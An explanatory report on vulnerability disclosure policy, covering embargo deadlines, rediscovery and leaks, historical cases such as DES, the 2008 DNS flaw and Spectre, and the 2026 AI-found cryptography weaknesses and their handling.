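The same rule applies to the vaccine. Suppose, for illustration, that a pandemic would have killed 250 of every million people, that vaccination would have saved 150 of them, and that the vaccine might have killed one in a million at most. Counting only deaths, vaccination was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above 1 in 150. A chance that high would have been hard to rule out in February. By December, ten months had passed without any spread, and nobody yet knew how large the vaccine's risk was. Starting the vaccinations and later stopping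 them may therefore both have been reasonable.

This rule treats the choice as now or never, but defenders can often wait for a clearer sign. Suppose that preparing after the sign would still avoid a fraction f of the loss. If that is worth doing, waiting costs on average

p × (C + (1 − f) × L),

because defenders pay only if the threat is real but then suffer part of the loss. Acting now costs C. Take the same company and a 20% chance. If late preparation would avoid 90% of the loss, waiting costs £4 million on average and acting now costs £10 million, so it should wait. If late preparation would avoid only 30%, waiting costs £16 million and the company should start at once. The two are equal at 60%.

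Preparations that are easy to reverse are worth starting on a weaker warning, because defenders can get back some of their money if the alarm is false. If the company could recover £8 million after a false alarm, acting now would cost £3.6 million on average, slightly less than waiting even in the 90% case.

In 1976 the swine flu vaccine took months to make, and the government could throw away unneeded doses but could not undo injections. That is an argument for making the vaccine at once and storing it until the virus reappeared. However, clinics vaccinated only about 4 million people a week, and at that rate, vaccinating the whole country would have taken a year. More people would have come forward in a real pandemic, though many would probably have caught flu first.

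Long preparation times make waiting riskier. Based on the survey averages, an organisation that needs ten years to replace its encryption and starts now faces a 28–49% chance that Q-Day comes before it finishes. If it waits five years for better evidence, the chance rises to 51–70%. A sign that arrives only a year or two before Q-Day would be of little use to it.

### Attacks that arrive unannounced

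Defenders may not know when the capability has arrived. Most of the 22 experts who answered a survey question about hidden research thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more. Google's researchers have stopped publishing the details of their best attacks, and Babbush and colleagues expect other programmes to become more secretive as they approach success. They think the first sign of a working machine might be the theft of cryptocurrency. About 1.7 million bitcoin sit in old accounts whose public keys anyone can read. But a government that wanted to read other countries' messages would have good reason to leave the coins alone, just as the NSA kept quiet about EternalBlue. A cautious defender should therefore plan for a date some years earlier than public research suggests.

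The threat may also come from somewhere defenders are not watching. In 2005, when American politicians were again warning of a flu pandemic, planners were mostly watching bird flu in Asia. The pandemic of 2009 came from a virus partly of swine origin that laboratories first identified in North America. Something similar may have happened with encryption in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in it. According to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), the companies did not disclose whether an attacker would need a quantum computer to exploit the weaknesses.

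## Keeping a software flaw secret until it is fixed

OpenAI and Anthropic have not revealed where in today's encryption their models found weaknesses. People who find ordinary software flaws usually also keep them secret while someone prepares a fix. Security specialists have argued since the 1990s about how long this secrecy should last.

### From private report to publication

Most researchers and software companies follow a procedure known as coordinated disclosure:

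1. A researcher finds a flaw and works out how to trigger it.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the vendor, meaning the company or project that makes the software.
3. The vendor reproduces the fault and confirms that an attacker could use it.
4. The vendor writes and tests a patch. If other companies' products contain the same code, it may let them into the secret so that they can prepare their own patches.
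5. The researcher and the vendor agree on a publication date.
6. The vendor releases the patch, and on that day or soon afterwards one of them publishes a description of the flaw.

A researcher who needs help can go to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre first tries to verify the report, and may turn down a valid one if the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy. If it accepts the report, it then tries to contact the vendor and starts planning for publication.

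The vendor's lead time starts when it receives the private report. Customers normally get no warning until the patch comes out, so they can't prepare during the embargo and benefit from it only if the vendor uses the time well.

### Publish at once, never, or by a set date

Supporters of full disclosure want researchers to publish flaws immediately, because attackers may already know about them, users can sometimes protect themselves by switching off a feature, and vendors tend to ignore private complaints. At the other extreme, some people want the vendor to decide when to publish, however long the repair takes, because they think any earlier announcement helps attackers.

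For over a decade, Google's security researchers reported flaws privately and waited for a fix before publishing them. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team therefore adopted a deadline, after which it would publish a flaw whether or not a patch existed.

CERT/CC had done this much earlier, with a 45-day rule that took effect on 9 October 2000 (CERT/CC 2000). CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation. But waiting indefinitely would not keep flaws secret, since frustrated researchers would publish them to force the vendor to act. The centre allows more time when the repair means changing a technical standard, and less when attackers are already using the flaw. The security trainer Alan Paller complained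 to Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days".

Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. From 2021, if a vendor met the deadline, the team waited 30 days after the fix was released before publishing, so that users had time to install it. By July 2025 the team had set the 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws that vendors had fixed or were still working on, and had published only 95 of them without a patch available.

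That month the team also began to announce, about a week after each report, which vendor and product the flaw affected and when the deadline would expire, without giving technical details. Willis (2025) explains that the team was finding many flaws in chips and their drivers. Phone makers can take a long time to pass a chipmaker's fix on to their customers, and with early notice the phone makers know to ask for it.

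Linux distributors work on a much shorter timetable. They package largely the same open-source software, so they share advance notice of flaws on a private mailing list. In *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, Openwall sets a maximum embargo of 14 days and prefers fewer than seven. It advises researchers to approach the software's developers first, so that a fix is ready to distribute when the 14 days begin. By Openwall's count, the median embargo across 139 reports from January to October 2026 was 6.7 days, although one lasted nearly 58 days. In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, Solar Designer (2023) concedes that 14 days may be too short for flaws in processors.

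### Why vendors wait too long

Arora, Telang and Xu make the economic case for a deadline in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a vendor decides when to release a patch and a public authority decides how long to keep the flaw secret. A patch costs the vendor more to make quickly, but its customers suffer most of the harm from attacks, so the vendor typically waits longer than would be best for society as a whole.

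A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a deadline changes this. Suppose a patch ready on day t costs the vendor £16 million divided by t. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who know of it cost users £10,000 a day. Once it is public, attacks cost users £100,000 a day until the patch arrives. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses, through lost sales and angry customers. Everyone installs the patch as soon as it is ready.

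| Deadline | Patch ready | Cost of patch | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 80 | £200,000 | £800,000 | £1.0 million |
| 40 days | Day 40 | £400,000 | £400,000 | £0.8 million |
| 15 days | Day 25 | £630,000 | £1,180,000 | £1.8 million |

On day 40, waiting another day would save the vendor £10,000 on the patch. Without a deadline, the extra day of attacks would cost it only £2,500, so it waits. If the flaw is due to be published that day, the extra day would cost it £25,000, so it delivers the patch on time. A badly chosen deadline can be worse than none. The 15-day deadline fails because the vendor finds it cheaper to deliver the patch ten days late, leaving the flaw public and unpatched in the meantime.

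In the full model, which also covers patch quality, giving vendors longer does not always produce better patches. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, the best period of secrecy is shorter, but earlier publication harms the users who can't.

### Whether publication hurries vendors

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested part of this reasoning on records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that collected flaw reports. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, so a vendor with a 10% chance of releasing one in a given week would have roughly a 24% chance once the flaw was public. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects patched faster than other vendors.

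The result supports threatening to publish a flaw more than it supports publishing it immediately. Suppose a vendor would take 60 days to fix a secret flaw. Immediate publication would replace those 60 days of secrecy with about 31 days in which every attacker knows about the flaw. This would reduce the overall risk only if a day of public knowledge were less than about twice as dangerous as a day of secrecy, which seems unlikely for most flaws.

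The Shape of Code (2016) plotted how long software flaws went unpatched, using non-experimental data from the early 2000s. The raw curve appears to contradict the belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. That may be because researchers handled the most serious flaws privately and vendors fixed those first, so it is important to compare flaws of similar severity.

Publishing a working exploit goes further than describing a flaw. The security company Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute examined 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that releasing exploit code before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies hurry to fix the problem.

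### When someone else finds the flaw

One way for an embargo to fail is rediscovery. Two studies from 2017 give very different rates for it.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, draws on data about more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that had used or stored them. It estimates that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year, and under 1% within 90 days. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after the exploits' developers found them.

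In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws, mainly in web browsers and the Android operating system. They estimate that 15–20% of flaws are found independently by at least two people within a year. For Android flaws, the share was about 20% within 90 days.

The studies counted different things. The flaws in RAND's study belonged to specialists who wanted exploits that would last, so they had reason to keep the ones other people were unlikely to find. Ablon and Bogart could also detect a rediscovery only if it became public, and would have missed any that were kept secret. Herr and his colleagues counted duplicate reports in vendors' records, including those never made public. Many researchers examined the vendors' software, often with similar tools and the promise of a reward.

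The higher rate is probably the better guide for a researcher reporting a browser flaw, while the lower one is more relevant to an intelligence agency deciding whether to keep an obscure exploit. Neither study measures how often the second finder is an attacker. A duplicate report to the vendor does little harm in itself, but it suggests that attackers could find the flaw too.

### Shorter deadlines in 2026

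Both rates are probably too low now that researchers use AI to find flaws. *Security bugs*, the instructions for reporting flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), warns that several researchers tend to find the same flaw with AI, often on the same day. It now requires anyone who finds a flaw with AI to treat that flaw as public.

Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, had argued for this rule on the grounds that a flaw anyone can find with standard AI tools is not a secret. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected that people still have to look in the right place, and an announcement shows them where. The instructions include a request that researchers not publish code that triggers the flaw, which partly addresses this objection.

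Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for the cloud software OpenStack, saw the same problem. So many reports were coming in that people were breaking embargoes by accident, and developers were putting secret reports into public AI services for help with repairs. But colleagues pointed out that AI searches still took time and money, and that what people type into these services takes about six months to reach a new model, longer than OpenStack's 90-day embargo. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) decided to keep embargoes but use them only when necessary.

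Other organisations have kept secrecy but shortened it.

| Organisation | Previous limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux | 90 days | 30 days from August 2026 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others |
| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 after a fix | 90 days in all, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |

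GNOME's (2026) reason would have applied without AI. Its developers usually fixed a flaw within three weeks or not at all, so the rest of the 90 days rarely produced a fix. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve, but gives no rate. Anthropic will still negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

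Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team dropped the extra 30 days because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Publication can still come later under the new rule. If a vendor fixed a flaw on day 10, the team would have published it on day 40 under the old rule, but now it normally waits until day 90.

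Vendors persuaded Project Zero to shorten its deadline in steps. They feared that a sudden change would expose users to flaws that vendors could not yet fix. Vendors might also have to fix the flaws Project Zero had found before more serious ones, and some might give up on deadlines they could not meet.

Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* suggests that this last worry is realistic. Of the 57 reports from 2026 that the team had closed by 3 November, half took 42 days or more, only 19 took 30 days or less, and 36 took 60 days or less. Another six had passed the 90-day deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android system or Pixel phones. Ian McKellar had argued in a comment on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that the team's credibility depends on holding Google to the same standard as its competitors, and the team did at least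 list Google's missed deadlines.

The simple model gives some support to the shorter deadlines. If rediscovery makes a secret flaw four times as dangerous, costing users £40,000 a day, the best deadline falls from 40 days to 25. The vendor would miss any deadline shorter than that. Shortening it further would require cheaper and faster repairs, which AI may also make possible.

### When the secret gets out

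An embargo can also fail if someone leaks the flaw. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with other affected companies because it has seen such sharing increase leaks and slow down patches. But when a flaw is in shared technology, there may be little choice but to share. In 2008, vendors quietly prepared a joint fix for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, before warning the public.

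The processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown were a harder case. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and a malicious program could use them to read passwords and other secrets. The flaws affected most computers and phones, and the repairs needed work from chipmakers, operating-system developers, browser makers and cloud companies.

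Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. Meanwhile, Linux developers had to make large and unusually urgent changes to how the system handles memory. They did so in public, and outsiders began to guess why. The Register reported the flaw in Intel's processors on 2 January, and the companies published the next day, six days early. The embargo had lasted 216 days, compared with Project Zero's usual 90.

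The secret was also at risk because two other teams found Meltdown independently. Even so, it lasted seven months, and there are no known attacks from that period. The secrecy mostly hurt those who had not been told. Intel told Congress that it had not informed US-CERT before the news became public. CERT/CC, which had not been told either, at first advised people to replace their processors. Smaller cloud companies had only days to prepare, while the largest had months.

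AI makes it easier to spot a security fix that is published without explanation. In May 2026 Hyunwoo Kim published a fix for a Linux flaw but explained its importance only to a closed list of security engineers, a common practice among Linux network developers. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) recounts that someone else noticed the change, worked out what it meant and told the public, which ended the embargo.

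It is harder to establish what happened with SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. A researcher demonstrated an attack on it at a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025. Microsoft released patches on 8 July, but by its own account attackers had started trying to use the flaws the day before. The patches were incomplete, and attackers soon got round them. They broke into the systems of more than 400 organisations, including the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China.

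Microsoft runs a programme that gives selected security companies details of flaws shortly before it releases patches, so that their products can recognise attacks from the first day. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, told The Register that members of the programme had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Childs concluded that someone had leaked the details, but nobody has publicly proved this. The timing fits a leak, though attackers could also have found the flaws themselves, especially after the contest showed that SharePoint was vulnerable.

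Microsoft tightened the programme anyway. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer receive sample attack code, only a written description when the patch came out. This reduces the risk of a leak but leaves those companies' customers without early protection.

### When the state must be told

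Since September 2021, China has required vendors to report a flaw in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it. The rules also restrict publication before a patch is ready and forbid sharing unpublished details with foreigners other than the vendor. Alibaba's cloud division reported a serious flaw in Log4j, which is widely used open-source software, to the project's developers but did not promptly tell the ministry. In response, the ministry suspended a partnership with the division for six months.

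Under a 90-day embargo, the Chinese government may therefore know about a flaw for 88 days before the public does. *Sleight of Hand* (Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, Atlantic Council, 2023) reports that the ministry shares what it receives with bodies that include an arm of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. A researcher who tells a vendor covered by the rules about a flaw can't assume that only the vendor will know, though this doesn't show that Chinese spies used any particular flaw.

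The European Union's reporting duties, which took effect on 11 September 2026 under the Cyber Resilience Act, are narrower. A manufacturer must report a flaw only if attackers are already exploiting it. The manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and 72 hours to send a fuller report. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

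By that stage at least one attacker has the capability, so reporting the flaw to the authorities gives away less than reporting one that only its finder knows about. But reporting it could still let more attackers learn of it before the patch is ready. While the law was being negotiated, dozens of security specialists warned that governments would build up a list of unpatched flaws that spies and criminals would want to steal. In exceptional cases, the final version lets a national team delay passing a report on to its counterparts in other countries.

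## Warning the public without revealing the attack

A private report is enough when one vendor can write the fix and send it to everyone. But some protections need work from thousands of organisations, and nobody can warn them all in secret. They need to know at least what to do and that it is urgent, and attackers will read the same warning.

Even a warning without details helps attackers, because they learn from it that there is something to find. Suppose a criminal group could spend £5 million looking for a weakness worth £100 million to it. If the group thinks it has a 2% chance of success, the search is worth £2 million on average, so the group won't go ahead. If a government warning raises that estimate to 50%, the search is worth £50 million. Details also shorten the search. If there are 40 equally likely places to look and the warning rules out all but four, the search takes about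 a tenth of the time.

People who knew of an attack have drawn the line in different places:

| Case | What they revealed | What they withheld | How long the secret held |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES cipher, 1970s | The finished cipher | The attack it was built to resist | About 16 years |
| DNS flaw, July 2008 | Patches, and that the flaw was serious | How the attack worked | 13 days |
| Google's quantum estimate, March 2026 | The size of the attack, with a proof | The attack program itself | No known end |
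| OpenAI and Anthropic, December 2026 | That weaknesses exist, and what to use instead | The algorithms affected and the methods | Outsiders were guessing at the algorithms within a day; the methods were still secret on 6 December |

### A defence without an explanation

In the early 1970s the US government wanted a standard cipher that banks and other businesses could use. IBM designed one, the NSA reviewed it, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

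By 1974 IBM's designers had discovered the attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a known way, and studies how the differences carry through the cipher. If the cipher is badly designed, the patterns reveal the key. IBM chose the tables central to DES to resist the attack. The NSA already knew of the method and asked IBM to keep it secret, because it would work against many other ciphers.

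Anyone could read the tables, but IBM would not fully explain them, and some outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. They also distrusted the NSA for persuading IBM that a short key was enough. In 1977, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued that a $20 million machine could try every possible key of that length in about a day.

The cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis around 1990. DES resisted the attack remarkably well, while FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, did not. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, confirmed that his team had known about the attack by 1974, designed the cipher's substitution tables to resist it, and kept it secret. Critics had wrongly suspected that the tables hid a weakness, but their complaint that the key was too short proved correct. In 1998 the Electronic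 Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

The secret lasted partly because few people outside governments studied ciphers in the 1970s. It also lasted because adopting the standard protected users, so nobody had to warn them. The secrecy hurt people who designed other ciphers, because they didn't know what those ciphers had to withstand.

### Thirteen days for DNS

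Early in 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in DNS, the internet's address system, that affected most of the major vendors' software. An attacker could plant false answers, so someone who typed a bank's address would reach the attacker's website instead. Sixteen specialists met at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March to plan a common fix. The vendors released patches together on 8 July, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate publicly about the flaw until he gave a talk on 6 August.

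The vendors chose a patch that added random numbers a forger would have to guess. This made DNS answers harder to forge in general, so someone studying the patch could not easily tell which attack it was meant to stop.

But some experts doubted there was anything new to fix. Kaminsky briefed a few of them privately to win their support, so more people knew the details. On 21 July another researcher, Thomas Dullien, published a good guess at the attack. The security company Matasano, where one of the briefed experts worked, then confirmed the details by mistakenly publishing a blog post it had prepared for later. Working exploits were public within about two days.

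Kaminsky ran a web page where people could test their DNS servers. By his count, 86% of the servers tested in the first days were vulnerable, compared with 52% of those tested on 24 July. This suggests that about two-fifths of the vulnerable servers had been patched, though people who run such a test are probably quicker than average to install a patch. The 13 days were useful, but too short for most of the vulnerable servers to be patched.

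### A proof in place of the attack

Google's March 2026 estimate for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography depended on new quantum circuits, the sequences of operations a quantum computer would carry out. Other scientists would normally need to see the circuits to check the estimate. Google's researchers withheld them and published a zero-knowledge proof to answer doubters.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. Ben shows Ann one ball in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them alone, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, Ann could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be less than one in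 a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

Google's proof uses much more complicated mathematics to similar effect. Readers can check the claims about the circuits without learning how to build them. The proof cannot show when anyone will have a quantum computer good enough to run the circuits, or that the team's assumptions about hardware are right.

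*Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) gives another reason to offer proof. A cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, so even an unfounded claim that someone can break it may do damage. Babbush and Neven consulted the US government before publishing and want other research teams to adopt the method.

Defenders lost very little when Google withheld the circuits, because they only needed to know roughly how large a machine the attack would take and that post-quantum cryptography would stop it. Rivals still learned that such small circuits are possible, and they don't need Google's if they can find others about as good.

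### The warning of December 2026

In the latest case, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies were testing models they had not released. They reported the weaknesses privately to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are keeping the exact dates secret, so outsiders can't tell how long the government knew before it warned anyone else.

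The first public sign came on 30 November, when The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. According to the report, quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), Chen feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

On 2 December the NSA told operators of the government's classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It cited AI companies' "recent discoveries" as well as the existing worry about quantum computers. In a second statement that day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and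 Oracle backed the call to migrate as soon as possible.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, gave a more alarming warning. Prince wrote that the company had been briefed on something that was "a big deal" and told people to assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), Prince later "walked back" the warning and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

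The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the discovery. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that it was new and valid but said it was not an immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

In their own statement, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed there was no immediate threat to the public. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They are adding safeguards so that their models don't help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, with critical systems moving sooner. The federal government's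 deadlines for its most important systems are 2030 and 2031.

### What outsiders worked out

The NSA asked operators to list the algorithms they use and look especially for those it does not approve, and gave examples. On the same day, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared those examples with the approved algorithms and concluded that one widely used group was probably broken or much weaker than expected (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a new quantum method would not be so urgent without a big advance in quantum hardware, and nobody had mentioned one.

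This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so the omission of an algorithm does not mean that it is insecure. According to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, the guidance contains no claim that the listed algorithms are broken, and the NSA had not approved any of them for national security systems in the first place.

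But the guess gained some support on 3 December, when Bruce Schneier (2026) added to his blog post *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that a source he considered reliable had told him much the same thing. He also reminded readers that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet use the weakness against a real system. Cook (2026) noted in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that the rumours had become more specific still by 5 December. By 6 December, neither the companies nor the US government had publicly confirmed any of them.

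If the guess is right, the identity of the weak algorithm stayed secret for about a day after the NSA's announcement. Attackers would still have to discover the method, which may be much harder. In 2008, a working exploit for the DNS flaw appeared two days after the flaw was explained, but attackers would learn far less from a good guess about which algorithm is weak.

### Anthropic's lattice results

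Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published separate mathematical results about lattice cryptography, and many people confused the two. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. NIST based several of its post-quantum standards, including ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, on very hard problems about finding points in a lattice. These standards use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make the calculations more efficient.

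Anthropic had shared the work on 16 November with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new body of 21 cryptographers who advise researchers on how to disclose such findings. The main result is a faster way for a quantum computer to attack some problems on structured lattices, but it is faster only for very large problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that using the new attack against NIST's current standards would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach.

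An attack can be an advance in theory and useless in practice. Suppose, for example, that the old attack takes 2^n steps on a problem of size n and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³).

| Size of problem (n) | Steps for old attack | Steps for new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^512 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^1,728 |

The new attack is hopelessly slow against the smallest version of the cipher. Against the largest, it is far faster than the old attack but still impossible to carry out. It is worrying because the work it requires grows slowly as the cipher gets larger. Designers normally expect a larger cipher to be much safer, but against this attack they would gain less protection than they thought.

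The results therefore reduce long-term confidence in structured lattices, as Anthropic acknowledged, but they don't make today's standards easier to break. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, though nobody knows whether the improvements will matter in practice. However, Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient. Other results in the same collection strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices.

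NIST (2026) assessed the published results and said on 3 December that it "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. The NSA's advice had initially puzzled Schneier, because the replacement algorithms are newer and less studied than the old ones and so might be more vulnerable to AI. Valsorda read the lattice results more hopefully, as a sign that the AI companies had examined ML-KEM and ML-DSA and found nothing worse. This is mildly reassuring, but the search has lasted only a few months and the models keep improving.

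CIRG recommends continuing the migration, since quantum computers could break the existing systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also encourages hybrids, which combine two algorithms based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. A hybrid of an old algorithm and a lattice one provides less protection if the old one turns out to be weak. CIRG therefore wants NIST to standardise a wider variety of designs, and wants organisations to build systems that let them replace an algorithm quickly.

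### Whether operators know enough

The privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian thinks officials disclosed too little. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he complains that NIST named no algorithms and that the experts who had been briefed were sworn to secrecy, which left everyone else with little information. He fears an upgrade on the scale of the Y2K repairs, but without the years of planning and testing. Rushed changes cost more and can put important systems out of action.

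Organisations can protect themselves without knowing the details of the attack because the remedy is already public. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and an organisation that adopts them is safe from the newly found weaknesses, whichever older algorithm has them. For systems that can't change yet, the NSA suggested larger versions of some established algorithms as a stopgap.

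Details of the attack would still help an organisation decide what to replace first. Suppose a company has 100 systems, can convert five a month, and has 20 that use the weak algorithm. If it doesn't know which algorithm is weak, it converts them in an arbitrary order. If attackers work out the method for themselves after 15 months, about five of the 20 will still be exposed. If the company knows which algorithm is weak, it can convert all 20 in four months. But if publishing the details lets attackers strike after two months, ten will still be exposed. Publication is better only if attackers would need more than three months to strike after the details are published.

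In this example, knowing the algorithm makes the urgent work five times as fast, because only a fifth of the systems use it. If 80 of the 100 systems used it, the work would be only 1.25 times as fast, and disclosing the details would hardly be worth the risk. The December weaknesses are in cryptography that protects the internet, and many organisations may therefore be closer to the second situation, which supports withholding the methods. There is less reason to withhold the algorithms' names if outsiders have already guessed them, since attackers can use the guess while cautious operators wait for confirmation.

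Critics can also object that the announcement shows rival laboratories what to look for. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". Two of them found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. Schneier expects OpenAI's restrictions on its researchers to help for only a few months, until open models catch up. If so, staying silent would have gained little time and left most defenders unaware that they needed to hurry.

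Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the attack, which only people with access to classified information can settle. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but the history of DES shows that the agency can know of an attack for many years before outsiders publish it. If it did know this time, an earlier warning could have prevented much of the rush.

Operators may soon get more guidance from NIST, which, according to Soghoian, plans to publish a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms. If the dates differ by algorithm, operators will know which to replace first without learning why, and outsiders will no doubt study the dates for clues.

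## What happens between a patch's release and its installation

The vendors who repaired DNS in 2008 chose a patch that revealed little about the flaw. Most patches reveal much more because they change only the code around the flaw, so an attacker can compare the old and new versions, find what changed and work out what was wrong.

When a patch is released, users begin testing and installing it, while attackers begin using it to develop an exploit that will work on any machine without the patch.

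### How long installation takes

Qualys, whose software tracks flaws on its customers' computers, analysed more than a billion repair records for Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The records cover flaws that attackers have already used, as catalogued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it was nine days in 2025. But 28 days after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of instances (one flaw on one machine) were still open, up from 27% the year before. About 9% of instances, or 47 million, had no prospect of repair in the near future.

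Patching evidently slows down after a quick start. If organisations closed half of the remaining instances every nine days, only about 12% would be open on day 28. The comparison is rough, because the nine days are counted from detection and the 28 from CISA's listing. Still, it suggests that the model of delay, in which defenders work at a steady rate, underestimates how long the slowest defenders take.

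The amount of patching work has also grown. Qualys counted 69 million vulnerability instances in 2022 and 527 million in 2025, though some of the increase may come from covering more machines. The share still open on day 28 fell from about 45% to about 35%, but the number rose from 31 million to 184 million.

Defenders in general are probably slower to patch than these figures suggest. Organisations that pay to track their flaws are likely to be quicker than those that don't, and the flaws in CISA's catalogue are the ones they have most reason to fix quickly. Qualys also sells automated repair, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that manual patching has reached its limit.

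### How soon attackers strike

Google and its subsidiary Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, produced the best-known figures for the average time between a patch's release and the first attack on the flaw. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. It was −1 day in 2024, according to the news site algeriatech.news, and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Kutscher (2026) in *M-Trends 2026*. A negative figure means that attacks began, on average, before the patch was released.

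A single very early attack can make the average time from patch to exploitation negative, even when most patches come first. If attackers exploit three flaws, one 30 days before its patch, another a day after and the third eight days after, the average is −7 days. The average also leaves out flaws that attackers never use, which are the majority. Mandiant (2026) bases its figures for 2025 on its own investigations of targeted attacks, and the spies behind many such attacks are more likely than ordinary criminals to have secret exploits.

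So the series is good evidence that attackers increasingly strike before a patch exists, but poor evidence of how quickly they can turn a patch into an exploit. Both matter because a patch is still useful after the first attack. At least two groups used the SharePoint attack of 2025 before Microsoft's late-July patches, and three more used it afterwards.

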